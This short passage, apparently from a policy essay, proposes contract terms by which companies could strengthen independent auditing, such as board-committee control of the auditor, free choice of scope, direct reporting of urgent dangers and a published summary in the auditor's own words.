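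The companies could fix part of the problem in the contracts they sign by December 31. Each could give its independent board committee, rather than its executives, the power to hire and dismiss the auditor. The contract could let the auditor choose what to examine, speak to any employee and report urgent dangers directly to the committee. It could also require the company to publish a summary in the auditor's own words, with cuts only for security and trade secrets. None of this requires a new law, but a company that dislikes its auditor could still decline to renew the contract.
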